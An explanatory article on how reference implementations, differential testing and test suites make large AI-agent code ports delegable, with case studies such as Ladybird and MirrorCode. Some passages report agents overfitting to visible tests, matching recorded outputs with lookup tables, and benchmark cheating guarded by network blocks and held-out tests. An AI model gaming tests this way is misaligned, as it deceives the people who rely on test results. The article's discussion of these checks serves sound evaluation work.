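# Reference implementations and test suites as conditions for delegating software work to AI agents

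## What delegation, ports, reference implementations and tests are

Delegating software work means handing it over and accepting the result without checking every step. During 2026 companies began to delegate very large software jobs to AI agents, including translating programs of several hundred thousand lines from one programming language into another. The best-known of these jobs had an existing program whose behaviour defined the right answer, and a large collection of automatic tests for checking whether the new program behaved the same way. Requests to design or improve a product usually come with neither, and people find them harder to delegate.

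Programmers who delegate work to an AI agent, rather than watching it work, can't catch mistakes as they happen. They see only the finished code, often far too much of it to read, and need some other reason to believe that it is right. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the shift towards delegation in a conversation that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog. With the earliest version, Wu read every permission request "extremely carefully" and frequently refused. With later models, the team delegates much of the routine implementation.

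*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. One of the characteristics it sorts tasks by is verifiability, or how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome. If a machine can check the result, as with a formal proof, the delegator does not have to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive human oversight. The paper derives a rule from this called "contract-first decomposition", under which the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The rule is meant for designing delegation systems and does not establish how much ordinary software work can be divided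 into such pieces.

### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a command, reads the output, edits some files and repeats until it marks the task as done. The harness, sometimes called a "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the tests and starts the next step.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI with the AI evaluator METR, shows how little a harness needs to contain. In the benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. According to Epoch AI, the harness gives the model a command line, a text editor, a tool that scores the current code against the visible tests, and a way to submit. Scoring does not end the session, so the agent can keep testing and repairing its code as long as its budget allows. When the session becomes too long for the model to take in at once,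 the harness condenses the earlier part. Everything runs in a sealed environment with no internet access, so the agent cannot look up the original program's code.

### A port and its reference implementation

Suppose a company has a timer program in Python, with a function that converts a typed duration to seconds. Given "1h30m", it returns 5,400. The company wants the same function in Rust, a language that compiles to fast code and rules out many memory errors. This job is a port, a rewrite of a program in another language or for another platform that is meant to keep its behaviour. Ports of large systems used to be slow and expensive. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent about $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java.

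The Rust programmer, whether a person or an AI agent, needs a specification, which is a statement of what the function must do. It can be written as prose, formal rules or tests. A prose specification might read: "a number followed by h, m or s, repeated as needed; return the total in seconds." This doesn't make clear how to handle "30m1h", "1h90m" or an empty input, but anyone can run the Python function to see what it does with each. A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour people treat as the definition of correct behaviour. The term comes from technical standards, where a committee may publish a model program alongside the written standard. In a port, the old program becomes the reference implementation even if nobody planned it.

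According to the *Conformance suite* of crowdcontrol, a small open-source project, a compliant version in any language must implement everything in a written specification, pass every case in a test suite, and match the results of a version written in Go. The Go version is the reference for any behaviour that the specification does not define. MirrorCode gives agents similar materials. They may run the original program with any arguments, and they get its documentation and some example tests, which together, in Epoch AI's words, "act as a precise specification".

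### Tests, and why some of them need porting too

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The test oracle is whatever determines the correct output, such as a stored value, another program or a person. A unit test runs one small part of a program, here by calling the duration function with "1h30m" and checking that it returns 5,400. An end-to-end test runs the whole program and checks only what a user could observe. In this case, it starts the timer with "1h30m" on the command line and checks what the program prints.

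This difference matters in a port because a Python unit test calls a Python function that no longer exists afterward. Someone has to translate the test too, and a mistake in the translation can hide a mistake in the code. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) gives this job to a separate agent, which takes the inputs and expected outputs from the original C tests. If a translated test does not compile, the agent must adapt the test without changing the program. If a C test calls a function with no Rust counterpart, the agent marks the test untranslatable, so the translated suite can have fewer tests than the original. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measures the translation of tests from C++ to Rust as a separate skill, and compares it with having an agent write new tests from the Rust code alone. An agent that works from the Rust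 code alone cannot see the original, so it has no way to tell whether the Rust code departs from the C++.

End-to-end tests mostly avoid the problem, because the command and the expected output stay the same whatever language the program is written in. Some suites are designed to be language-independent. The conformance tests for Google's *Protocol Buffers*, a format for exchanging data between programs, are all contained in one tester process, which communicates over a pipe with a separate program written in whatever language the developer wants to check.

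With a reference implementation, nobody has to write down expected outputs. Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and treating any disagreement as a possible fault. For the duration function, a person who cannot read Rust could run a short script that feeds ten thousand strings to the Python and Rust versions and lists every string for which their outputs differ.

### The request that has no answer key

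Another request about the same function might be "make it easier for users to enter durations." An agent could accept "90 minutes" and "1:30", add buttons for common values, or write a clearer error message. It can't determine which of these to do by running the old function. The old function may reject "1:30", and that may be what users are complaining about. If the agent makes the function accept "1:30", somebody still has to decide whether that means ninety minutes or ninety seconds.

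The existing tests can still catch regressions, which are behaviours that worked before a change and no longer do. For example, "1h30m" should presumably still give 5,400. But an agent that changed nothing would pass them all. To find out whether entering durations has become easier, the company would have to decide whether "easier" means fewer keystrokes or fewer mistakes, and then watch people enter them.

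Open-ended product work is building or changing software when nobody has settled in advance what a good result would be. Delegating it means handing over authority as well as labour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, observes that a vague instruction gives the agent considerable authority over how it carries out the task, and so new ways to depart from what the user expected. So far people seem to keep the larger choices. Anthropic's research on the use of Claude Code found a clear division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. A port fits that division because the old program already determines what to build.

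### From single functions to whole programs

Researchers were using tests to judge machine-translated code well before agents existed. In 2020 Lachaux and colleagues, at Facebook, trained a model called TransCoder to translate between C++, Java and Python. They would have liked to translate whole projects but settled for single functions, which were short enough for the model to process and simple to check with unit tests. They measured "computational accuracy", the share of translations that gave the same output as the reference function on every test input. On a test set built from 852 functions that existed in all three languages, the model's first attempt was right for 80.9% of translations from Java to C++ but only 24.7% from Python to Java. From C++ to Java, 60.9% were right although only 3.1% matched the reference text exactly, which is a good reason to run translated code instead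 of comparing its text with the reference. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) pointed out that the model's accuracy remained unknown for language features that the test programs lacked. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) used tests in training. Its method generated unit tests automatically, discarded translations that failed them and trained the model on the rest, which raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average.

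The unit of work then grew, first to classes and repositories and by 2026 to entire programs. In February 2026 a developer of the Ladybird browser reported porting parts of its JavaScript engine to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, with byte-for-byte identical output required (quoted in Willison, 2026). The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so this was closer to supervision than to delegation. In July Bun (2026) described a million-line port of its JavaScript runtime. In the same month the developers of the MirrorCode benchmark reported that the model Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of some 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. They estimated that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to a passage quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter (2026), leading models of a year earlier would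 have scored about 30% on the benchmark and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. In September *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) described a port of the software that runs GitHub's coding agent to 800,000 lines of production Rust.

### Two forms of the claim

These successes suggest either a strong or a weak claim about what delegation requires. The strong claim is that an agent can take over a large piece of software work only if a reference implementation and a thorough test suite both exist. The weak claim is that these two aids greatly raise the chance of success but are not necessary. One well-documented case of an agent completing a large job without one or both of them would refute the strong claim. Testing the weak claim requires comparing success rates with and without the aids, preferably on jobs that are otherwise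 alike.

A general reason to expect such a link is what Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) calls the generator–verifier gap: for many problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking along its rows, columns and boxes, however long it took to fill in. Where the gap is wide, a delegator can use an unreliable worker, because bad answers are easy to detect and the worker can try again. But checking can also be harder than producing a solution, so a port can be hard to trust even when it has a good reference. Claude wrote a first version of the core of the Rust service in about a week, but customers of a live system come to depend on quirks that no test covers, so Anthropic had to find a separate way to establish that the two versions matched.

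Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026) supports both forms of the claim. It calls a "strong judge" a prerequisite, since without one a project has no exit condition and no measure of success. It also says that a missing test suite need not stop the work, because an agent can build one and the original code is the ground truth either way. In its example, a developer porting a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both programs and compared the results. The two passages are compatible if "prerequisite" means that a dependable check must exist before the work ends, whether or not the project started with one. On that reading, the strong form of the claim is false insofar as it requires an existing test suite.

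Ryan Greenblatt gives evidence for the weak form in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He compared "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. He estimated that the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's standard set of tasks. He had earlier expected a factor of about four. He drew on his own trials and on demonstrations such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost alone, and he found agents especially good at replicating existing software. He attributes the long horizon to agents' ability to write a test suite and then improve a program against it for a very long time, so that an occasional bad decision does little lasting harm. The estimate is rough, and it compares different kinds of task rather than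 the same task with and without a reference or tests. Greenblatt notes that the two sets also differ in other ways, including how far an agent can get by small successive improvements, so some of the factor of 20 may have little to do with checking.

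## How a reference implementation settles what the program should do

A short script can generate a million duration strings as test inputs in seconds, but somebody still has to know how many seconds each one stands for. Researchers call the difficulty of determining the right output the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is right. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker used "non-testable" for programs that have no oracle, or whose right answers are too hard to work out in practice. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) noted that researchers had studied the automatic generation of test inputs for nearly four decades, but that none of the advances helped with checking the outputs, which a person still had to do by hand for most testing in industry.

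An existing program removes most of this work. The prose specification of the duration function did not mention the order of the units, so a programmer could treat "90m1h" in at least three ways: add the parts and return 9,000, stop reading when a larger unit follows a smaller one and return 5,400, or report an error. Running the Python function to see what it does takes a moment. If it returns 9,000, that is the right answer for the port, even if nobody ever thought about such strings.

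### Correctness relative to a reference

A port is correct relative to the reference implementation on a given set of inputs if the two programs' outputs match for every input in the set, under a stated comparison. The comparison might require identical bytes, or it might ignore trailing spaces or small rounding differences.

An input is anything that affects what the program does. For command-line programs, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts both the arguments and any text the user feeds in. It scores a rebuilt program by the fraction of N test inputs x for which C(x) = R(x). A score of 1 means that the programs are equivalent on those N inputs, but doesn't guarantee that they are equivalent on any others. Testers also tend to forget some kinds of input, such as the command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables that McKeeman (1998) lists in *Differential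 Testing for Software*. When McKeeman's team first generated compiler flags at random, the first test showed that one compiler could not compile its own header files.

Ideally X would contain every possible input, but no general method can show that two programs are equivalent on all of them. Suppose R prints "5400" and stops, while C first runs some other program Q and then prints "5400". The two are equivalent exactly when Q eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concludes that any tool for finding differences between programs must sometimes miss a difference or report one that does not exist. People can still prove particular pairs of programs equivalent, but for a large port they usually compare the programs' outputs on a sample of inputs.

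If two programs disagree on one input in 10,000, the chance that n random inputs all miss the disagreement is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 10,000 inputs and 5% for 30,000. The choice of inputs matters at least as much as their number. A random string of keyboard characters is almost never a valid duration, so both functions would reject nearly all such strings, and ten thousand matching rejections would be very little evidence that the port adds hours to minutes correctly.

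### Differential testing

McKeeman developed differential testing at the computer maker Digital on C compilers, which turn source code into programs that a machine can run. Working out by hand what a large random program should do is hopeless, so the testers fed each generated program to several existing C compilers. They kept the cases where the results differed, or where some of the compilers crashed or ran forever. They then cut each case down to the shortest version that still exposed the problem, so that a developer could understand it.

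Most of the effort went into generating good inputs. McKeeman describes seven levels of input, from random characters up to programs that follow a realistic model. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into symbols. The first interesting differences came at the fourth level, where the generator declared every variable and used consistent types, so that some of the programs ran. McKeeman thought the technique was especially useful when a new implementation replaces old software and has to behave identically, as in a port.

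The best-known later example is Csmith, a generator of random C programs from the University of Utah. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains that each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the values of its global variables. If the same program prints different checksums when built with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. This holds only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined" behaviour and 52 kinds of "unspecified" behaviour for which correct compilers may differ, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, although developers had been checking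 these compilers against fixed test suites for years.

With three or more compilers, the Utah team could treat the majority answer as probably right. In a port, the owner has declared the old program correct, so no majority is needed, and every disagreement counts against the new program until a person decides otherwise. A trusted program can also serve as the reference for new software that is not a port, as the established compiler GCC did for the C compiler that Claude wrote.

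### Source code, executable or recorded outputs

An agent porting the duration function might have the Python source, a copy of the program that it can run but not read, or only a file of past inputs and outputs.

The source code is the most informative of these. An agent that reads the Python loop can see that it adds units in any order, which settles "90m1h" and every string like it. The agent can also find branches that guessed inputs might never reach, such as a special case for durations of exactly 24 hours. It can translate one function at a time and, if it can also run the original, insert print statements to compare intermediate values. Epoch AI points out about MirrorCode that an agent without the source has to devise a structure for the whole program.

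An agent can run an executable to see the correct output for any input, but it has to think of the input first. *ProgramBench*, a benchmark that researchers at Meta and two universities released in May 2026, gives agents a compiled program and its documentation but no source code. The paper (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) calls the executable a "comprehensive but opaque oracle" and compares running it to asking a product manager what the output should be when a user types a certain command. An agent that runs the same command as a hidden test can observe the behaviour being checked. The researchers audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a flag or subcommand missing from the documentation.

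Agents often ask too few of these questions, or forget the answers. Chen and colleagues examined attempts to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has many built-in functions. An agent running a small Qwen model mainly tried the functions named in the introductory documentation. One running GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions near the start, but never returned to six of them and left them out of its program, so it failed 126 tests. Chen and colleagues therefore had a separate agent explore the executable before any coding began. It tried extreme values, deliberate errors, combinations of flags and small variations that reveal exact formatting, then wrote up its findings as a specification. Across four models and all 200 ProgramBench tasks, this raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%. The exploring agent could take up to 1,000 additional steps, so some of the gain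 may come from the extra work rather than from exploring before coding. It also had to judge when the specification was complete, since nothing could check that.

Recorded outputs give the agent the least information. A file that records 5,400 as the output for "1h30m" doesn't show what "90m1h" should return unless somebody once tried it, so the agent has to guess the rule from examples. It could even match every recording with a lookup table that contains no rule. MirrorCode guards against this by holding out an average of 34% of the tests. Recordings are still useful when nobody can run the old system, or when running it again would send real payments or emails.

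### Comparing intermediate results: the Ladybird port

Comparing only final outputs leaves an agent free to design the new program, but it can miss faults. Suppose the Python function first splits "5h5m" into the pairs (5, h) and (5, m) and then adds them up. A port that attached each unit to the wrong number would get (5, m) and (5, h) but still return the correct total of 18,300. Comparing the pairs would expose the fault and show where it was, but only if the port also produced pairs. A port that kept a running total instead would have none to compare.

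In February 2026, the developers of the Ladybird browser moved the front end of their JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The front end reads a script and builds a syntax tree, which represents the script's structure. It then turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling (2026) explains in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that these stages were a natural starting point because they are fairly self-contained and because test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, covers them extensively.

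The requirement of identical output meant that the Rust front end had to build the same syntax trees and generate the same bytecode as the C++ one. Matching bytecode is a powerful check because the rest of the engine then receives the same instructions and should behave the same way. Kling, the project's founder, reports that every tree and all the bytecode matched, with no regressions on 52,898 test262 tests and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Like the matching output, "no regressions" is a result relative to the C++ version. It means that the port broke nothing that had worked before, but both versions could still fail some of the tests.

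Kling also browsed the web with both front ends running in lockstep and compared their output for every script encountered, which tested them on inputs that no test author had thought of. The Rust version became the default that month, but according to Ladybird (2026), the C++ version remained available, along with a setting that runs both and compares them.

Producing the 25,000 lines of Rust took about two weeks, and Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand. Kling chose what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, steered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through hundreds of small prompts, and afterwards asked different models to look for mistakes. The port is good evidence that a reference can provide a very strict check, but because Kling directed the work so closely, it is much weaker evidence that agents could have done the job unattended.

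To generate identical bytecode, the Rust version imitates details such as how the C++ version assigns temporary values to storage slots. Kling admits that the Rust code reads like translated C++ and plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the original. Any simplification that changes the bytecode will rule out an exact comparison with the C++ version's output, and the developers will then have to rely more on tests of what scripts do.

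### Copied bugs and looser comparisons

Kling ranked compatibility with the C++ version first and correctness "a close second". That order makes sense for a port, but it means the port reproduces the original's bugs. If the Python duration function ignores a number without a unit, it returns 3,600 for "1h30", and a faithful Rust version does too.

Barr and colleagues judge a test oracle against an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Comparison with a buggy reference is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts a port that returns 3,600 for "1h30" and rejects one that returns the 5,400 the user probably meant. A team can fix such a bug after the port is finished, when it knows that any new difference between the versions is deliberate. Fixing it during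 the port makes each disagreement harder to interpret.

Exact comparison also fails when the reference has no single correct output. A program that prints the current time will print something different a second later. A program that does several things at once may finish them in a different order on each run, so a fair comparison has to accept any permitted order. The definition of an oracle that Barr and colleagues use allows for this. Programs that never finish are also a problem. About 10% of Csmith's random programs apparently ran forever, so the testers set time limits, which cannot distinguish an endless program from a slow one.

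Arithmetic with fractions causes subtler problems. Computers store most fractions as rounded approximations, called floating-point numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. McKeeman's test programs printed only a few significant digits for this reason. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment on missile-defence software in which all 27 programmers were given a function that compared numbers with limited precision. Four of them still compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but with rounding and a tolerance they gave different answers in borderline cases. A wider tolerance would hide more of these disagreements, but it would also hide any real fault of the same size.

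### When separate programs share a mistake

Knight and Leveson tested a proposal by some engineers to compare programs without a trusted reference. Two or more teams would write the same program independently, and testers would assume an output was correct whenever the versions agreed. This works only if the teams rarely make the same mistake.

The 27 programmers were students at two universities who each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more, for which a separate, heavily tested "gold" program supplied the correct answers. The experimenters compared 241 values per test, and a program failed if any of them was wrong. Only the launch decision was a true output, and the other 240 values were intermediate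 results. Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all of them passed more than 99% of the tests.

Suppose that program i of 27 fails a random test with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that no program fails is then P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all i of pᵢ times the chance that the other 26 succeed. Two or more fail, which is a shared failure, with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this gives about 127 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed together. More than one student, for example, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

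The experiment also shows that a modest test can easily miss real faults. One program used the wrong index into a list in a single place, which caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. A program with only that fault would have passed all 200 acceptance tests about 77% of the time.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would have been expected in a million tests, but there were 429. Many programs contained the same geometric error. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which for a long, flat triangle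 is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and with several harnesses, which fits the conclusion of Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

A broader study supports the same conclusion, which would otherwise rest on one specification from the 1980s. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 short contest problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that percentage fell below 30%. Some of the shared failures may occur because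 certain inputs are hard for everyone, not because the models reason alike, but either cause misleads a tester who relies on agreement.

Agreement between programs is still useful. In the agents' version of the missile experiment, single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, while groups of three that voted averaged 131. Shared mistakes are not inevitable either. The Csmith team never saw two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong output, and suggested this was because most compiler bugs arise in stages where the compilers represent programs very differently.

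Shared mistakes are largely not a problem when porting an established program, because whatever the old program does is correct by definition. They are a risk when no old program exists and an agent writes a second version to check the first. If the same model writes both, their answers may match only because it misread the specification twice. Nogueira and colleagues found that using different models makes shared mistakes less common, but the two versions' mistakes are still far from independent.

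## What makes a test suite good enough to rely on

Running the old duration function gives the right answer for any one string, but a port also has to handle strings that nobody compared. A team that delegates the port accepts it largely because it passed a test suite, so the tests should resemble what users do and fail when the code is wrong. An agent working alone for hours also needs test results that are repeatable, quick and specific enough to locate a fault. For a port, the tests have to work in both languages.

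### Line coverage and mutation score

The most common measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter and measures how many of the true and false outcomes of the code's decisions the tests produce. Neither measures whether the tests check the results. A test that calls the duration function with "1h30m15s" and ignores the answer runs the lines for hours, minutes and seconds, and it would pass even if the answer were wrong.

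Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a missing statement. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If the tool makes 200 mutants and the tests kill 170, the score is 85%. Somebody should look at the remaining 30. A few may behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them, but the others show where tests are missing.

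Suppose the Python function converts hours to seconds with `3600 * n`, and a mutant uses `3600 / n`. The test "1h30m" runs this line, so the line counts as covered. But n is 1, so both versions give 3,600 and the mutant survives. Adding the test "2h" kills it, because the right answer is 7,200 and the mutant returns 1,800.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 100 small Python programs with human-written tests. On the 82 programs where mutation testing finished, the human-written tests covered 99.37% of lines on average but killed only 88.3% of mutants. The study also evaluated tests written by ten configurations of language models. Their line coverage was also too close to 100% to rank them. Their mutation scores were similar to those of the human-written tests or slightly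 higher, but the scores include only the suites that ran, and just 17.8% of DeepSeek Chat's did.

*Mind the Gap* (2023) recommends looking at coverage and mutation score together when deciding where to add tests. A file with high coverage and a low mutation score contains code that the tests run but barely check.

Inserted faults are only a stand-in for real ones. Two earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, found that coverage and mutation score largely stopped predicting how well a suite detects faults once the researchers compared suites of equal size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question with over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, mutation score and some kinds of coverage were useful for comparing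 how well different models' tests caught the real bugs. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage was no longer a reliable guide. Mutation testing did not apply, because it requires tests that pass on the original code and a test that exposes the bug fails on that code. A port resembles the case with corrected code, because the reference implementation counts as correct by definition.

A port can also contain faults that no measurement of the old code would reveal. Python integers can be as large as memory allows, so the Python function has no separate code for large numbers, and tests can cover every line without trying one. A Rust version that stores seconds in a 32-bit integer can hold at most about 4.3 billion, so it cannot store the value of "2000000h", which is 7.2 billion seconds.

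### What a full pass implies about real use

A test suite can be used to estimate how often users will run into a failure only if its tests are a random sample of what users do. Coverage and mutation score don't indicate that frequency.

Suppose a team draws n inputs at random from a log of everything users have typed, and the port gets all of them right. Let p be the port's failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on a random input from real use. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is exactly 5%:

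(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 2,000 tests, it is 0.15%. A port with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this bound still allows up to 1,500 failures in a million runs, which may be far too many for a payment system. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million tests.

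Engineers have used the same reasoning for nuclear safety. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a reactor when sensor readings become dangerous. The software had to fail at most once per 1,000 such emergencies, and the utility company wanted 99% confidence that it met this requirement. At that confidence level, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.6, and the exact answer is 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Everyone involved accepted that the company's simulator produced a representative sample of emergencies and that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly to each one. In a port, the reference implementation can show whether a response is correct, but a representative sample has to come from somewhere else, such as a log of real use.

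Developers mostly write tests for features they have just added, bugs they have just fixed and inputs they expect to cause trouble. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) calls this "debug" testing and contrasts it with "operational" testing, which picks inputs according to how often they occur in use. A skilled tester may well find more faults by debug testing, but only operational testing directly supports an estimate of reliability. It also tends to first find the faults that cause frequent failures.

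The bound can be badly wrong for tests of the other kind. Suppose 2% of users type durations with a space, as in "1h 30m", but no test includes one. A port that rejects every such string can pass all 2,000 tests and still fail 20,000 times in a million runs, more than 13 times the calculated bound. Adding ten thousand more tests without spaces would lower that bound without reducing the failures.

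The bound also fails if the agent used the tests while writing the program, because the calculation assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. If an agent keeps fixing failures until every test passes, the result doesn't show whether the program works on other inputs.

Drawing new tests for each attempt only partly solves the problem. Littlewood and Wright point out that if a program takes the 4,603-emergency test often enough, it will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. In the smaller test, a port with a failure rate of 0.15% has a 5% chance of passing 2,000 new random tests, so an agent that submits 20 versions, none better than the last, has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Littlewood and Wright therefore propose counting earlier failures. If the reactor software fails on the 1,000th emergency, their rule requires 5,635 further successes after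 the repair, instead of about 4,600. The rule assumes that the repair does not introduce a new fault, which is generous for code that an agent is rapidly rewriting.

A simpler remedy is to hold out some tests, which the agent never sees while working and the team uses only to judge the result. If the held-out tests are also a random sample of real use, and the team runs them once, the 3/n bound applies. *SpecBench* (2026) uses the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests to measure how far agents work towards the tests instead of the task.

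### Repeatable, quick and specific results

An agent has little besides test results for judging whether its last change was a mistake. If a test sometimes fails on correct code, the agent may try to "repair" that code. Even rare false failures add up in a large suite. If each of 2,000 tests independently fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct program passes the whole suite only about 13.5% of the time.

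Dependence on the clock, the network or the exact versions of other software commonly makes tests unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI leaves 16 of these tasks out of its evaluations because they do not run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Some have tests that need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating.

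The software that reads test results can also be wrong. SWE-bench extracted test names and results from a text log by pattern matching. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that when one test's entry ran over two lines, the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. With a better parser, they found errors in the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks, along with 79 wrong solutions that the benchmark had counted as passes.

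A test suite's speed limits how often an agent can check its work. In the 14 hours that an agent spent rebuilding gotree for the MirrorCode benchmark, it could have run an hour-long suite at most 14 times and a one-minute suite at most 840 times. With a slow suite, an agent may make many changes between runs and then have to work out which one caused a failure. It can instead run a few relevant tests after each change and the whole suite less often, but then it may find out late that it broke something elsewhere.

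A good failure message helps an agent find the fault faster. "Input 90m1h: expected 9000, got 5400" suggests that the program stopped reading when it reached a larger unit, while "1 of 2,000 tests failed" says almost nothing about the cause. Unit tests are better at locating faults because each runs only a little code, but a failed end-to-end test could be due to almost anything in the program.

### Wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected

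Benchmarks provide some of the best evidence about how good ordinary test suites are, because many agents attempt the same tasks and researchers can recheck the verdicts. These audits have found many errors, including incorrect solutions that passed and correct solutions that failed.

An early example is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that average 10 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates more tests with a language model and by altering existing inputs. The added tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), the EvalPlus version of HumanEval averages 784 tests per problem.

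The tasks in SWE-bench are larger. Each comes from an issue, usually a bug report or a request for a change, that a developer has already resolved. The agent gets the issue's description and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests that accompanied the developer's fix, which are hidden from the agent, and must not break other tests that passed before.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues looked for wrong solutions among those that had passed their tests. They had a language model write more tests, then compared each agent's solution with the developer's, and two of them reviewed the disagreements by hand. In one task, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values in x and y. The original test had values missing from both, and an agent's solution passed it but crashed when only x had a missing value. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient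 tests, and 92 of the 584 solutions that had passed those tasks were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later searched more aggressively and found many more. It first added tests for code near the developer's fix that no test had run. It then had a language model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed every existing test, and added tests to reject them. This is mutation testing with more realistic faults. One task required the program to convert a database password to text before passing it on, but the original test only used a password that was already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion had passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions from the top 30 agents, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the rejections may be unfair, since language models decided by majority vote which of the model-written solutions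 were wrong, although the researchers tried to remove tests that depended on details of the developer's solution.

These searches began with solutions that had passed, so they were bound to find mostly weak tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that began with failures instead. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. For one of these tasks, the tests covered three issues that the developer had fixed together, but the agent received the description of only one.

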